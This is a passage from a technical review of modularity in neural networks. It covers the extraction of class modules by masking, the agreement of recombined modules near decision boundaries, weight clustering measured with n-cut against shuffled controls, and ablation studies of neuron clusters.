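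NuWa also doesn't divide the model into class modules. Wei and colleagues show that a pretrained transformer can do without many of its units when it has fewer classes to recognise. They don't report how much the masks for different groups of classes overlap, or whether the model could still recognise the other classes if one group's units were removed.

Later work has isolated the parts of frozen transformers that handle single classes. Żukowska and colleagues extracted a circuit for every ImageNet class from ViT-B that kept near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections between components. Lee and colleagues masked neurons in a frozen DeiT-small to get ten modules, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The overlap between modules stayed within the limit they had set, but the recombined modules disagreed with the original network too often on images near the boundary between two classes.

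## Do the modules together decide as the original network does?

Researchers mostly judge recombined modules by whether they match the original network's accuracy. This can miss changed decisions, because accuracy stays the same if the modules gain as many correct answers as they lose. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) explains that two classifiers can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to a share equal to the sum of their error rates. If each is 90% accurate, they may agree on every input or disagree on as many as a fifth of them.

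Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured such changes in image classifiers converted to run on other software. One version of the convolutional network ResNet-50, which stores its numbers with 8 bits instead of 32, lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy on 7,854 pictures but changed 4.07% of the decisions, or about 320. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. The other hundred or so changes replaced one wrong label with another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

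The same thing happens in language models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found 145 test results in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why compression often corrects about as many answers as it spoils. The original model's wrong answers tend to have a smaller lead over the second choice than its right answers do, so compression changes a larger share of them, and some of the new answers are right.

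Pruning researchers have compared networks' decisions on individual inputs since at least 2019. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares a group of pruned networks with a group of unpruned ones and lists the pictures for which the most common label differs between the groups. *As easy as PIE* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Comparing groups helps to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. Comparing groups is also important for class modules, because two searches for a mask may give different results.

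### Close decisions change first

The logit margin of an input is its largest logit minus its second largest. The margin is zero at the decision boundary between two classes, where their logits are tied for largest.

Suppose the original network gives a picture logits of 5.0 for cat, 4.8 for dog and 1.0 for ship. If the cat module returns 4.7 and the dog module 4.9, the recombined classifier labels the picture a dog. The same small changes would not alter the label of a picture with logits of 9.0, 3.0 and 1.0. In general, if no logit changes by more than d, only pictures whose top two logits differ by 2d or less can change label.

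Rane's results for an 8-bit version of DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer, fit this pattern. Rane measured margins in probabilities. The tenth of pictures with the smallest margins accounted for 84% of the changed labels. About 31% of the pictures in that tenth changed label, compared with 0.6% of the rest.

Heavier damage also changes confident decisions. In two networks designed for phones, 8-bit conversion changed between 10% and 98% of decisions, depending on the network and the software. The original margins then predicted less accurately which decisions would change.

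### A definition with three limits

Lee and colleagues used these close decisions to define when a network can be divided. The class modules must meet three conditions:

- **Agreement:** among inputs near the boundary, the recombined modules disagree with the original network on at most a share ε.
- **Separation:** the Jaccard index between any two modules is at most γ.
- **Size:** each module keeps at most a share 1 − η of the units.

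In the experiments, ε is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. The undivided copies described earlier would meet the first condition perfectly, but the other two rule them out.

Ideally, an input counts as "near the boundary" if a small change to it would change its label. Computing an input's exact distance to the boundary is infeasible for deep networks, so Lee and colleagues instead test the 20% of inputs with the smallest logit margins. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) stresses that the logit margin differs from this distance, since the margin is measured at the network's output and the distance at its input.

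In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the two measures in 32 networks trained to resist small malicious changes to a picture. The rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 in 30 of them, but 0.28 and 0.43 in the other two. They note that distance may not be meaningful in fragile networks, where every picture lies close to the boundary. The 20% of inputs in Lee and colleagues' test are therefore best understood as those on which the network's decision was narrowest, and they may not be the easiest to push across the boundary.

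### How SAVED builds and checks the modules

Lee and colleagues' procedure, SAVED, begins with one detector per class. Each detector is a full copy of the network with two outputs, the logit of its own class and the largest of the other logits. To recombine the detectors, the program chooses the class whose detector gives the highest logit for its own class.

Next, the program creates inputs close to the boundary. It changes an ordinary input in small steps, guided by the network's gradients, until the label flips. The result may lie well beyond the boundary, so the program tests the midpoint between two inputs with different labels, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten rounds reduce the gap to about a thousandth of its original width. The program then adds these inputs to the ordinary data.

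It then learns a mask for each detector while the network's weights stay frozen. Every neuron or channel (the output of one kernel) has an adjustable score, which a sigmoid function converts into a number between 0 and 1. The network rounds this number to 0 or 1, but gradient descent ignores the rounding so that the scores can change gradually. The loss combines classification error with a penalty for keeping neurons or channels, and the target is to remove half of them.

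The published algorithm trains each mask separately, and its loss does not compare the masks of different classes. Lee and colleagues mention optional terms that reward separation, but the algorithm includes only a term that favors small masks.

Finally, the program checks the three conditions. It adds an allowance for sampling error to the measured disagreement, which at 95% confidence is

√(ln 40 / 2n)

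for n inputs near the boundary. For 14,000 inputs, the allowance is about 0.0115. It covers only the luck of the sample, not any error from using logit margins in place of distances.

### One pass and several failures

The language experiments used BERT-small, a text transformer, to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four (AG News).

| Measure | DBPedia-14 | AG News | Limit |
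|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement near the boundary | 0.0521 | 0.2125 | |
| Disagreement plus sampling allowance | 0.0636 | 0.2473 | 0.1 |
| Largest overlap between two modules | 0.3629 | 0.3950 | 0.5 |
| Units kept by each module | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Result | pass | fail | |

The combined classifier passes on DBPedia-14, but some of its modules do badly alone. The median detector disagreed with the original on 6.75% of boundary inputs, but the worst disagreed on 50.7%, about as often as random guessing would. Lee and colleagues explain that other detectors can compensate for one detector's errors. The recombination rule also ignores every detector's second output, so damage to that output can ruin a detector's own yes-or-no answer without affecting the combined decision. A developer who wanted to reuse only the worst detector's class would still have a poor module.

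The AG News result also shows that changed decisions can cancel out in a more detailed measure than accuracy. Lee and colleagues compare tables that give the share of texts with each combination of predicted and correct label. Every changed decision moves a text from one cell to another. If none of these moves cancelled out, the total difference between the tables would be twice the disagreement, or 0.425, but the reported difference is only 0.170.

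Lee and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the masks on DBPedia-14 to test whether agreement and separation are both necessary. One, Wanda, scores weights by their size and by activation statistics. Another uses the mutual information between a unit's activation and the label.

| How the masks are chosen | Disagreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED, all units start with equal scores | 0.0521 | 0.3629 |
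| SAVED, starting scores based on weight size | 0.1272 | 0.9223 |
| Wanda, single weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 |
| Wanda, whole units | 0.3795 | 0.9885 |
| Mutual information, whole units | 0.3491 | 0.8668 |

When Wanda removes single weights, the modules make almost the same decisions as the original network, but any two of them may share up to 99.7% of their weights. The 14 modules are in effect one smaller network, so agreement with the original is not enough to show that the modules are class-specific. This result doesn't show that good agreement requires so much sharing, because Wanda's scores may differ too little between classes to produce different masks.

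Like DeiT-small, the convolutional network ResNet-34 failed on CIFAR-10. Its modules were separate enough, but they disagreed too much with the original network near the decision boundary. DeiT-small came closer to passing. Masks over single weights preserved more of the original network's decisions but produced nearly identical modules.

Lee and colleagues' summary tables mark these vision results only as passes or failures, without disagreement rates, though others may be able to calculate the rates from the public code and saved models. The rates matter because even mild damage to a network can push disagreement past the 10% limit. The accuracy of Rane's 8-bit DeiT-tiny differed from the original's by only 0.06 points, yet among the 20% of pictures with the smallest margins, at least 15% changed label. The comparison is rough because Rane used other pictures and a network with 1,000 possible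 labels, but modules that fail this standard could still form a useful classifier.

### Is an overlap of 0.363 low?

An overlap of 0.363 is close to the 0.33 expected by chance for two masks that each keep half of the units.

With this many modules, the reported maximum overlap of 0.363 also could not have been much lower. If 14 modules each keep half of the units, the average unit belongs to seven modules, and the average overlap between pairs is at least 0.30, so the maximum must be at least 0.30 too. The average is therefore between 0.30 and 0.363, a range that includes the chance level.

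The limit of 0.5 excludes little besides near-copies. Two modules that each keep half of the network can share two-thirds of their units and still pass. Random masks would typically pass if each kept less than about two-thirds of the network's units.

The starting scores seem to affect the overlap more than the network does. The largest overlap was 0.363 with equal starting scores and 0.922 with scores based on weight size, although the weights and the task were the same. When all units start equal, small differences in the gradients may decide which half is kept. The result shows that different halves of BERT-small can act as different detectors, but not that each half is specific to its class.

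A simple control would be to swap the masks between categories. If the mask learned for one category worked equally well in another category's detector, passing the test would be evidence of spare capacity rather than of a division by class.

Part of the reported trade-off between agreement and separation also comes from module size. Lee and colleagues found this trade-off across several levels of pruning, but larger modules generally preserve more of the original network's decisions and overlap more by chance. Raising the share of units kept from 50% to 70% raises the chance overlap from 0.33 to 0.54. A trade-off that remained at a fixed module size, after subtracting chance overlap, would be better evidence that the classes need the same units.

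### Do language models divide more easily than vision models?

Lee and colleagues conclude that BERT stores information about classes in sparse, separate parts, while vision models spread it across shared features. The evidence for this contrast is thin. Their comparison of architectures lists BERT as passing, but BERT passed on only one of the two text datasets. The comparison includes only two vision networks, both tested on the same dataset.

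They suggest that AG News may be harder because it has only four classes, so each detector must handle a wider range of texts with half the units. They also acknowledge that the datasets differ in vocabulary, subject and how finely they divide topics. Researchers could test the effect of the number of classes directly by merging DBPedia-14's categories into four broader ones and repeating the experiment.

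The choice of boundary inputs may also favour DBPedia-14. The 20% rule selects the inputs on which the network is least confident, even if its confidence on them is high. Fine-tuned BERT models typically classify about 99% of DBPedia-14 correctly, so many texts in the bottom fifth may still have wide margins. On a harder dataset, the same fifth could contain many near-ties. Without knowing the size of these margins, we can't attribute the difference between 5% disagreement on one dataset and 21% on another to how the networks are organised.

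Architecture does not fully explain the contrast either. BERT and DeiT are both transformers, yet DeiT failed. The kind of input, the number of classes, the pretraining and the difficulty of the task could each contribute. To separate these causes, researchers would need several text and image datasets with similar numbers of classes and similar margins.

### From close decisions to all decisions

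Lee and colleagues also prove a theorem about all inputs. If disagreement near the boundary is at most ε, and inputs away from the boundary that change label make up at most a share δ of all inputs, then

overall disagreement ≤ ε + δ.

The proof adds the disagreement on boundary inputs to the disagreement on all other inputs. For DBPedia-14, a fifth of the texts are boundary inputs, and 5.2% of those changed label, which adds about one percentage point to the overall disagreement. The other four-fifths contribute δ, which the boundary test does not measure.

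The theorem is therefore useful only if δ is known or there is good reason to think it is small. Rane's measurements suggest that δ is small for mild changes, such as the 8-bit conversions that preserved accuracy. They suggest otherwise for severe changes, because if most of a network's decisions change, many confident ones must change too. Removing half of the units from every detector is a large change, and each detector loses a different half, so their logits may change by different amounts.

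Researchers could measure δ by running the original network and the recombined modules on the whole test set. They could then sort the inputs by margin and report disagreement for each tenth, to show whether the changes are concentrated near the boundary. They could also repeat the mask search, since modules from separate searches may disagree with each other. In one of Rane's tests, two 8-bit versions of DeiT-tiny, prepared with different samples of 256 images, disagreed with each other on 4.16% of decisions, more than the 3.65% on which the first version disagreed with the original.

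### What a failed search can show

Lee and colleagues describe the vision failures as a sign of intrinsic limits. The failures persisted across several levels of pruning, starting scores and types of mask, which makes a single bad setting an unlikely explanation. But all of these experiments searched for masks in a similar way and covered a tiny fraction of the possible masks. DeiT-small has 18,432 hidden units in its MLPs alone, which allow 2¹⁸⁴³² masks for each class.

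Some of the fixed choices could also have caused failures. The search aimed to remove the same share of units for every class, but some classes may need more units than others, and Lee and colleagues propose varying this share. The recombination rule compares raw logits from differently masked networks. If the cat detector's logits shrink and the dog detector's don't, the combined classifier will be biased towards dogs even when each detector is still accurate on its own. A small calibration layer, like the one used with MODA's replacement modules, might correct such errors without changing any mask, though it would need its own control.

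The results are reasonable evidence that this procedure doesn't find faithful, separate modules in two ordinarily trained vision networks. They don't rule out that such modules exist or that vision transformers can acquire them. Bi and colleagues obtained small class modules by training vision transformers to separate the classes, but they judged the modules by their accuracy after fine-tuning. Applying the boundary test to those transformers before fine-tuning would show whether training for separation also preserves close decisions.

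## Do the weights of trained networks form clusters?

The methods described so far run pictures through a network and search for the units that each class uses. When such a search fails, the search method may be at fault. Another approach looks for groups in the weights without using pictures or classes. It can't show which class a group serves, but if a network consisted of ten nearly separate class modules, its weights should form groups with few links between them.

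Filan and colleagues first measured weight clustering in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), then extended the work in a 2021 paper that replaced the earlier one.

### From a network to a graph

For a fully connected network, Filan and colleagues' graph of neurons and absolute weights also includes the input pixels and the logits. Weights of 2 and −2 count the same, and the graph leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs.

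In the graph of a convolutional network, each point is a channel, and the strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the kernel weights that connect them. Filan and colleagues leave out the input and the final fully connected layers, so the graph doesn't include the layers that turn features into class scores.

For a split into k groups X₁ to X_k, the score is

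n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the link strengths of every neuron in the group, so a link inside the group counts twice.

For example, a network might have inputs a and b and outputs c and d. The links a–c and b–d have strength 1.0, and the links a–d and b–c have strength 0.1. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, the links between them have a total strength of 0.2, and each group has a volume of 2.2. The n-cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2, or about 0.18.

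If both strong links move to input a, the network has the same four weight values as before but no good split. Links a–c and a–d now have strength 1.0, and b's two links have strength 0.1. The old groups give an n-cut of 1.20. The best possible split puts b alone and the other three neurons together, which gives 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/4.2, or about 1.05.

Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group. In the first network, that share is 9%. In a large, evenly linked network split at random into 12 equal groups, about 11/12 of each group's link strength would leave the group, giving an n-cut of about 11.

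### How spectral clustering finds the groups

Finding the split with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large graph. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Put the link strengths in a matrix A, with one row and one column per neuron. Put each neuron's total link strength on the diagonal of a second matrix, D.
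2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
4. Use each neuron's entries in these eigenvectors as its k coordinates.
5. Sort the neurons into k groups by their coordinates with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each neuron to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the middle of its group.

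In the first small network, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 has the same entry for every neuron, so it doesn't separate them. The next eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.18, has entries 1, −1, 1 and −1 for neurons a, b, c and d. This places a and c at one point and b and d at another, and k-means recovers the two pairs.

The easier problem drops the requirement that each neuron belong wholly to one group and lets neurons take any coordinates. Von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) stresses that the result is not guaranteed to be close to the best split. On certain ladder-shaped graphs, a related version of the method always cuts lengthwise through many rungs, even though cutting two links would have been enough. A high n-cut can therefore mean either that the network has no clean groups or that the algorithm missed them.

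### Results for fully connected networks

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then continued training while pruning 90% of the weights. They included pruning because pressure to use fewer connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biology. They divided each network into 12 groups.

Two measures use the resulting n-cut. Absolute clusterability is based on the n-cut itself, compared with that of untrained networks. Relative clusterability compares it with the n-cuts of 50 copies of the network in which the weights within each layer are randomly shuffled. By chance, a network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 copies less than 2% of the time.

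The table shows averages over five MNIST networks for each type of training. The L1 and L2 penalties, described earlier, discourage large weights.

| Training | N-cut before pruning | Shuffled | N-cut after pruning | Shuffled | Networks below all shuffles after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
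| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so training without a penalty produced slightly cleaner groups, and pruning made them even cleaner. The networks trained without a penalty also scored better than all their shuffled controls before pruning. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar.

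The groups are still far from separate. After pruning, links to neurons outside the group account for an average of 74% of a group's link strength, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the figures are 70% and 77%. These figures support the 2020 paper's description of its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The effect of dropout surprised the researchers, who had thought it might spread connections out by discouraging neurons from relying on a few inputs, any of which may vanish. But the result fits Qian and colleagues' finding that noise which grows with activity favours modular connections. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, also found much more modularity with dropout, although they grouped units by how similarly they behave rather than by their weights.

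The L2 results need some caution because the row describes a selected set of networks. Some networks originally had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained them until the n-cut was clearly above zero.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were a clear exception. The 2020 paper divided each network's neurons into four groups and compared the network with 320 shuffles. Without dropout, all ten Fashion-MNIST networks and seven of the ten MNIST networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks was, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 42% of test pictures correctly, so the exception may not apply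 to good classifiers, but it still counts against the 2021 paper's conclusion that fully connected image classifiers trained without L1 or L2 penalties are reliably more clusterable than their shuffles.

### Results for convolutional networks

Small convolutional networks, with three layers of 64 channels, mostly showed no relative clusterability. After pruning, the unregularised MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 10.46, compared with 10.03 for their shuffled copies. No pruned network on either dataset had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, whatever the regularisation. Unpruned MNIST networks trained with an L2 penalty did have a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies, 8.05 compared with 10.25, but pruning these networks raised it to 10.75. Filan and colleagues call the effects of L1 and L2 penalties irregular and think some of the apparent clusters are spurious.

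A version of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 was relatively clusterable only with both dropout and pruning. After pruning, all five networks trained with dropout were more clusterable than every shuffled version of their weights (6.34 against 7.98), as were four of the five trained with both dropout and an L2 penalty. Without pruning, only one of the 25 VGG networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. Dropout is common but pruning is not, so these results don't show clusters in a typical network of this kind.

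The ImageNet results are closer to ordinary use because Filan and colleagues used six networks that other people had already trained. They compared each network with 100 copies whose weights had been shuffled.

| Network | N-cut | Shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
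| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

All six networks, none of them a transformer, were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, which is good evidence that training arranges the weights in a non-random way. But the effect is small. ResNet-50's n-cut is only 1.4% lower than that of its shuffles, though this gap amounts to dozens of standard deviations because the shuffles hardly vary.

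More recently, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to single layers in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* and measured the share of squared weight that stays inside the groups. With two groups, this share was 0.6 for a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 for a random split. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and conclude that the groups are "highly enmeshed".

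### What does shuffling control for?

Uneven weights can produce groups even when they are placed at random. If all four links in the small example have strength 0.55, the best n-cut is 1.0. Two links of 1.0 and two of 0.1 have the same total strength and can be placed in six ways. Two placements give a best n-cut of 0.18 and four give 1.05, so random placement lowers the average to 0.76. A shuffled control has exactly the same weights in each layer, so it includes this effect.

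Sparse graphs are also easier to split. Researchers who study networks in general often use a score called modularity, which is different from n-cut:

Q = Σ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²].

Here L is the number of links in the graph, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of link ends in that group. The second term is roughly the share of links expected inside the group by chance. A graph's modularity is the highest Q of any split.

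*Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews proofs that the modularity of a random graph is roughly proportional to 1/√m over a wide range, where m is the average number of links per point. By this rule, a random graph that loses nine-tenths of its links would become about three times as modular.

The same happens with n-cut when Filan and colleagues prune a network. Pruning lowered the n-cut of unregularised MNIST networks by 1.14, but it also lowered the n-cut of their shuffled copies by 0.98. About 86% of the drop therefore comes from having fewer and more uneven weights, regardless of how those weights are arranged.

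As a further control, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the weights that survived pruning, which kept the same pairs of neurons connected. These copies had lower n-cuts than the fully shuffled ones, so pruning had removed links in a pattern that favours clusters. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the strengths of the remaining links also contribute to the clustering.

Even when all links have equal weight, a search through many possible splits will find one that looks good. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) considers a graph of 200 points in which each pair has a 2% chance of being linked. A random split into seven equal groups puts about eight links inside each group, and Q is close to zero. But there are so many possible splits that one of them typically has about 36 links inside each group, which gives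 a Q of about 0.49 even though the graph has no built-in groups.

The best split of a graph should therefore be compared with the best split of a random graph. McDiarmid and Skerman warn that comparing it with a random split of the same graph is likely to give a false positive. Filan and colleagues avoid this problem by running the same search on every shuffled copy. Golechha and colleagues' figure of 0.5 is for a random split, so some of the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 probably comes from the search. This strengthens their conclusion that ordinary training leaves the groups enmeshed.

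Shuffling within layers also preserves the network's overall layout. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six ImageNet networks, but its shuffled copies score almost as low. Its clusters therefore come mainly from the parallel branches in its design and very little from what it learned.

### What does shuffling leave uncontrolled?

Shuffling changes how link strength is distributed among neurons. Suppose training produces the second small network, in which both strong links belong to input a. Its best n-cut is 1.05 and its shuffles average 0.76, so it would count as less clusterable than chance. But this compares a network with one dominant neuron to copies that mostly lack that particular imbalance. A control that kept every neuron's total link strength fixed would allow only the original arrangement of these weights.

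This may explain the strange results for L1 penalties, where pruned MNIST networks had an n-cut of 10.06 and their shuffled copies 2.72. If the strong weights are concentrated on a few neurons, shuffling scatters them and may leave many small, nearly detached pieces that are easy to separate. The unregularised VGG networks show a similar gap before pruning, with 8.19 for the networks and 3.82 for their shuffles. A control that preserved each neuron's total weight might remove the gap, but these networks still wouldn't be clear examples of modularity, because their own n-cuts are high.

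Shuffling also can't show whether the researcher chose the right number of groups. Giving the shuffled copies the same number of groups makes the comparison fair, but spectral clustering returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the network has that many. Filan and colleagues used four groups in 2020 and 12 in 2021. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) used 16 or 32 when testing whether the groups have functions.

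For pruned, fully connected networks, dividing the network into 4, 7, 10 or 12 groups gave similar results. With two groups, none of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled versions. This is probably because the two-way split with the lowest n-cut separates early layers from late ones, and shuffling weights within layers hardly changes the n-cut of such a split. If all the surviving weights had equal strength, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, and the measured values were between 0.31 and 0.33.

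Qian and colleagues choose the number of groups by sorting the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian and finding the largest gap between consecutive values. If a network divides cleanly into four groups, the largest gap comes after the fourth eigenvalue. A typical classifier may have no clear gap, because most of its link strength crosses between groups.

Choosing the split with the highest modularity also avoids fixing the number of groups beforehand, but it can miss small groups. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a detached part of a graph that consists of two groups joined by a single link. If the whole graph has m links and the detached part has fewer than √(2m), the split with the highest modularity never separates the two groups. With 40,000 links, roughly the number left in Filan and colleagues' pruned networks, the limit is about 283 links. Removing the single link would separate the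 two groups but barely change the modularity score, so a stable score doesn't guarantee stable groups.

The most serious problem is that networks with different weights can compute the same function. A ReLU neuron changes only negative values, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every picture.

Suppose inputs a and b each connect to hidden neurons c and d, which each connect to outputs e and f, and all eight weights are 1. The best n-cut for two groups is 1.0. If we multiply c's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, and do the reverse for d, the network still computes the same function. But the strong links now join a and b to c, and d to e and f, so the groups {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} have an n-cut of about 0.02.

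The shuffled control doesn't remove this effect, because shuffling starts from the rescaled weights. Of the 36 ways to place the strong and weak links within the two layers, 22 give a best n-cut above 0.5, so the rescaled network would look more clusterable than most of its controls.

Filan and colleagues noted that rescaling doesn't make a network more modular "in any real sense". When they trained networks to be clusterable, they prevented rescaling by fixing the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every training step. The same correction would turn the rescaled example back into the original. They don't describe applying it to the ordinarily trained, fully connected networks. For convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output, they adjust the link strengths to account for that rescaling. There is no particular reason to think that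 ordinary training forms groups through rescaling, but repeating the measurements with a fixed scale would be an easy way to check.

### Do clusters come from having classes?

Filan and colleagues also varied the task, which gives some indirect evidence about classes. They first trained fully connected networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks couldn't learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights. Training for fifty times as many epochs, without pruning, didn't change this result. So updating the weights through training is not enough to produce clusters.

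With only 3,000 noise pictures and no dropout, the networks memorised every label. After pruning, each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. They were about as clusterable as the networks trained on real digits. Clusters can therefore form in the weights even when pictures with the same label have nothing in common, so finding clusters is not evidence that different parts of a network handle different meaningful classes.

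Another experiment placed two digits side by side in each picture. In one version the digits came from the same class, and the label was that class. In the other they came from random classes, and the label was the last digit of their sum. The second task suits a network that processes each half separately and then combines the results. After pruning, networks trained on it had an average n-cut 0.72 below their shuffles, compared with 0.11 for the first task. With pictures of clothing, the gap between the two tasks was much smaller (0.41 compared with 0.35). Like Qian and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that separate inputs encourage separate groups, but image classes don't have separate inputs.

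The closest test of whether weights cluster by class used a dataset that mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. Labels 0 to 4 belonged only to the line pictures and labels 5 to 9 only to the digits. If the network processed the two kinds of picture in different regions, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either dataset alone. The average was 8.26, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. When every label included both kinds of picture, the n-cut was 7.96, so keeping the two kinds in separate classes did not produce cleaner groups.

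Filan and colleagues give no shuffled controls for these mixtures and note that the line pictures are artificial, so the result is only suggestive. But lines and digits differ far more than cats and dogs do, yet mixing them did not produce a visible division in the weights.

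## Do different clusters of neurons do different jobs?

Even a clean split of the weights would not show that the groups of neurons do different jobs. Suppose a network has two unconnected halves, each trained to recognise all ten digits, and adds their outputs to produce the logits. The weights divide perfectly, apart from those leading into the logits, but both halves do the same job, so removing one would not harm recognition of any particular digit more than the others.

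A network can also keep two functions separate in combinations of neurons, without any clusters. For example, a network with inputs a and b could have two linear hidden units that compute a + b and a − b. Half their sum gives back a, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives back b. Each output depends on only one input, but both hidden units connect equally strongly to both inputs and both outputs, so they can't be divided into one cluster for each function.

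To learn what a cluster does, researchers have to remove it, or measure what its neurons respond to and affect.

### Ablating clusters in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues clustered the neurons of classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built one graph from the weights, as Filan and colleagues had, and another from activations, with stronger links between neurons whose responses to images were more correlated. They clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. When a cluster spanned several layers, they split it into one group per layer. They then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

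They ablated each group and measured the drop in overall accuracy. They also measured the spread across classes, which is the largest drop for any class minus the smallest. If accuracy drops by 30 points on cats, 5 on ships, and somewhere in between on every other class, the spread is 25 points. Ablating a group that serves one class should produce a large spread.

In a third test, which used no ablation, Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite each group of neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can excite a whole group, the group's neurons probably detect related features.

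For each test, they scored a group as

2x / (x + μ),

where x is the group's result and μ is the average for its random counterparts. A score of 1 means no difference, and the maximum is 2. The table shows average scores for clusters found in the weights of whole networks.

| Network and data | Loss of accuracy | Spread between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
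| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

In the ablation tests, the average cluster mattered more than a random group of neurons in only seven of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method. However, a second statistic, based on how each cluster ranked among its random counterparts, was above chance in all 20. This means that the number of highly important clusters was greater than chance would produce, although many clusters hardly mattered.

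The spread between classes averaged below 1 in all 20 combinations, so the typical cluster was less class-specific than a random group. Low total damage could explain this in some networks, because a group can't have a large spread if ablating it barely reduces accuracy. It can't explain the result for VGG-16, where ablating a cluster did more damage than ablating a random group, but the damage was more even across classes. The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 are a partial exception. Their average spread was very low, but by the ranking statistic they had unusually many clusters with a large spread, which would be worth examining individually.

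The image test gave better evidence of specialisation. In VGG-16 and the similar VGG-19, weight clusters responded to their best image roughly 9% to 22% more strongly than random groups did. Clusters found from activations in the CIFAR-10 networks responded about twice as strongly, but this is partly a result of how they were selected, since neurons with correlated responses should be easier to excite together. The generated images seldom increased the network's confidence in one class. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters perform coherent subtasks that don't correspond to classes.

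### Grouping neurons by their causes or their effects

Whether two neurons do the same job also depends on whether a job is defined by what activates a neuron or by how the neuron affects the output. For example, two neurons might both respond to round shapes, but one might raise the logit for 0 while the other lowers the logit for 1.

Lange and colleagues tested how much this matters in 249 small networks trained on MNIST, each with hidden layers of 64 units. They used two "upstream" measures of similarity, which compare what drives two units, and two "downstream" measures, which compare what the units affect. One of each kind is

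upstream similarity = |covariance of hᵢ and hⱼ over pictures|

downstream similarity = |average over pictures of Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂hⱼ)|,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of the two units and yₖ is the logit for class k. The derivative ∂yₖ/∂hᵢ is the change in that logit per small change in the unit. The other upstream measure compares the units' sensitivity to individual pixels, and the other downstream measure uses the classification error instead of the logits. With and without normalisation, this gave eight versions.

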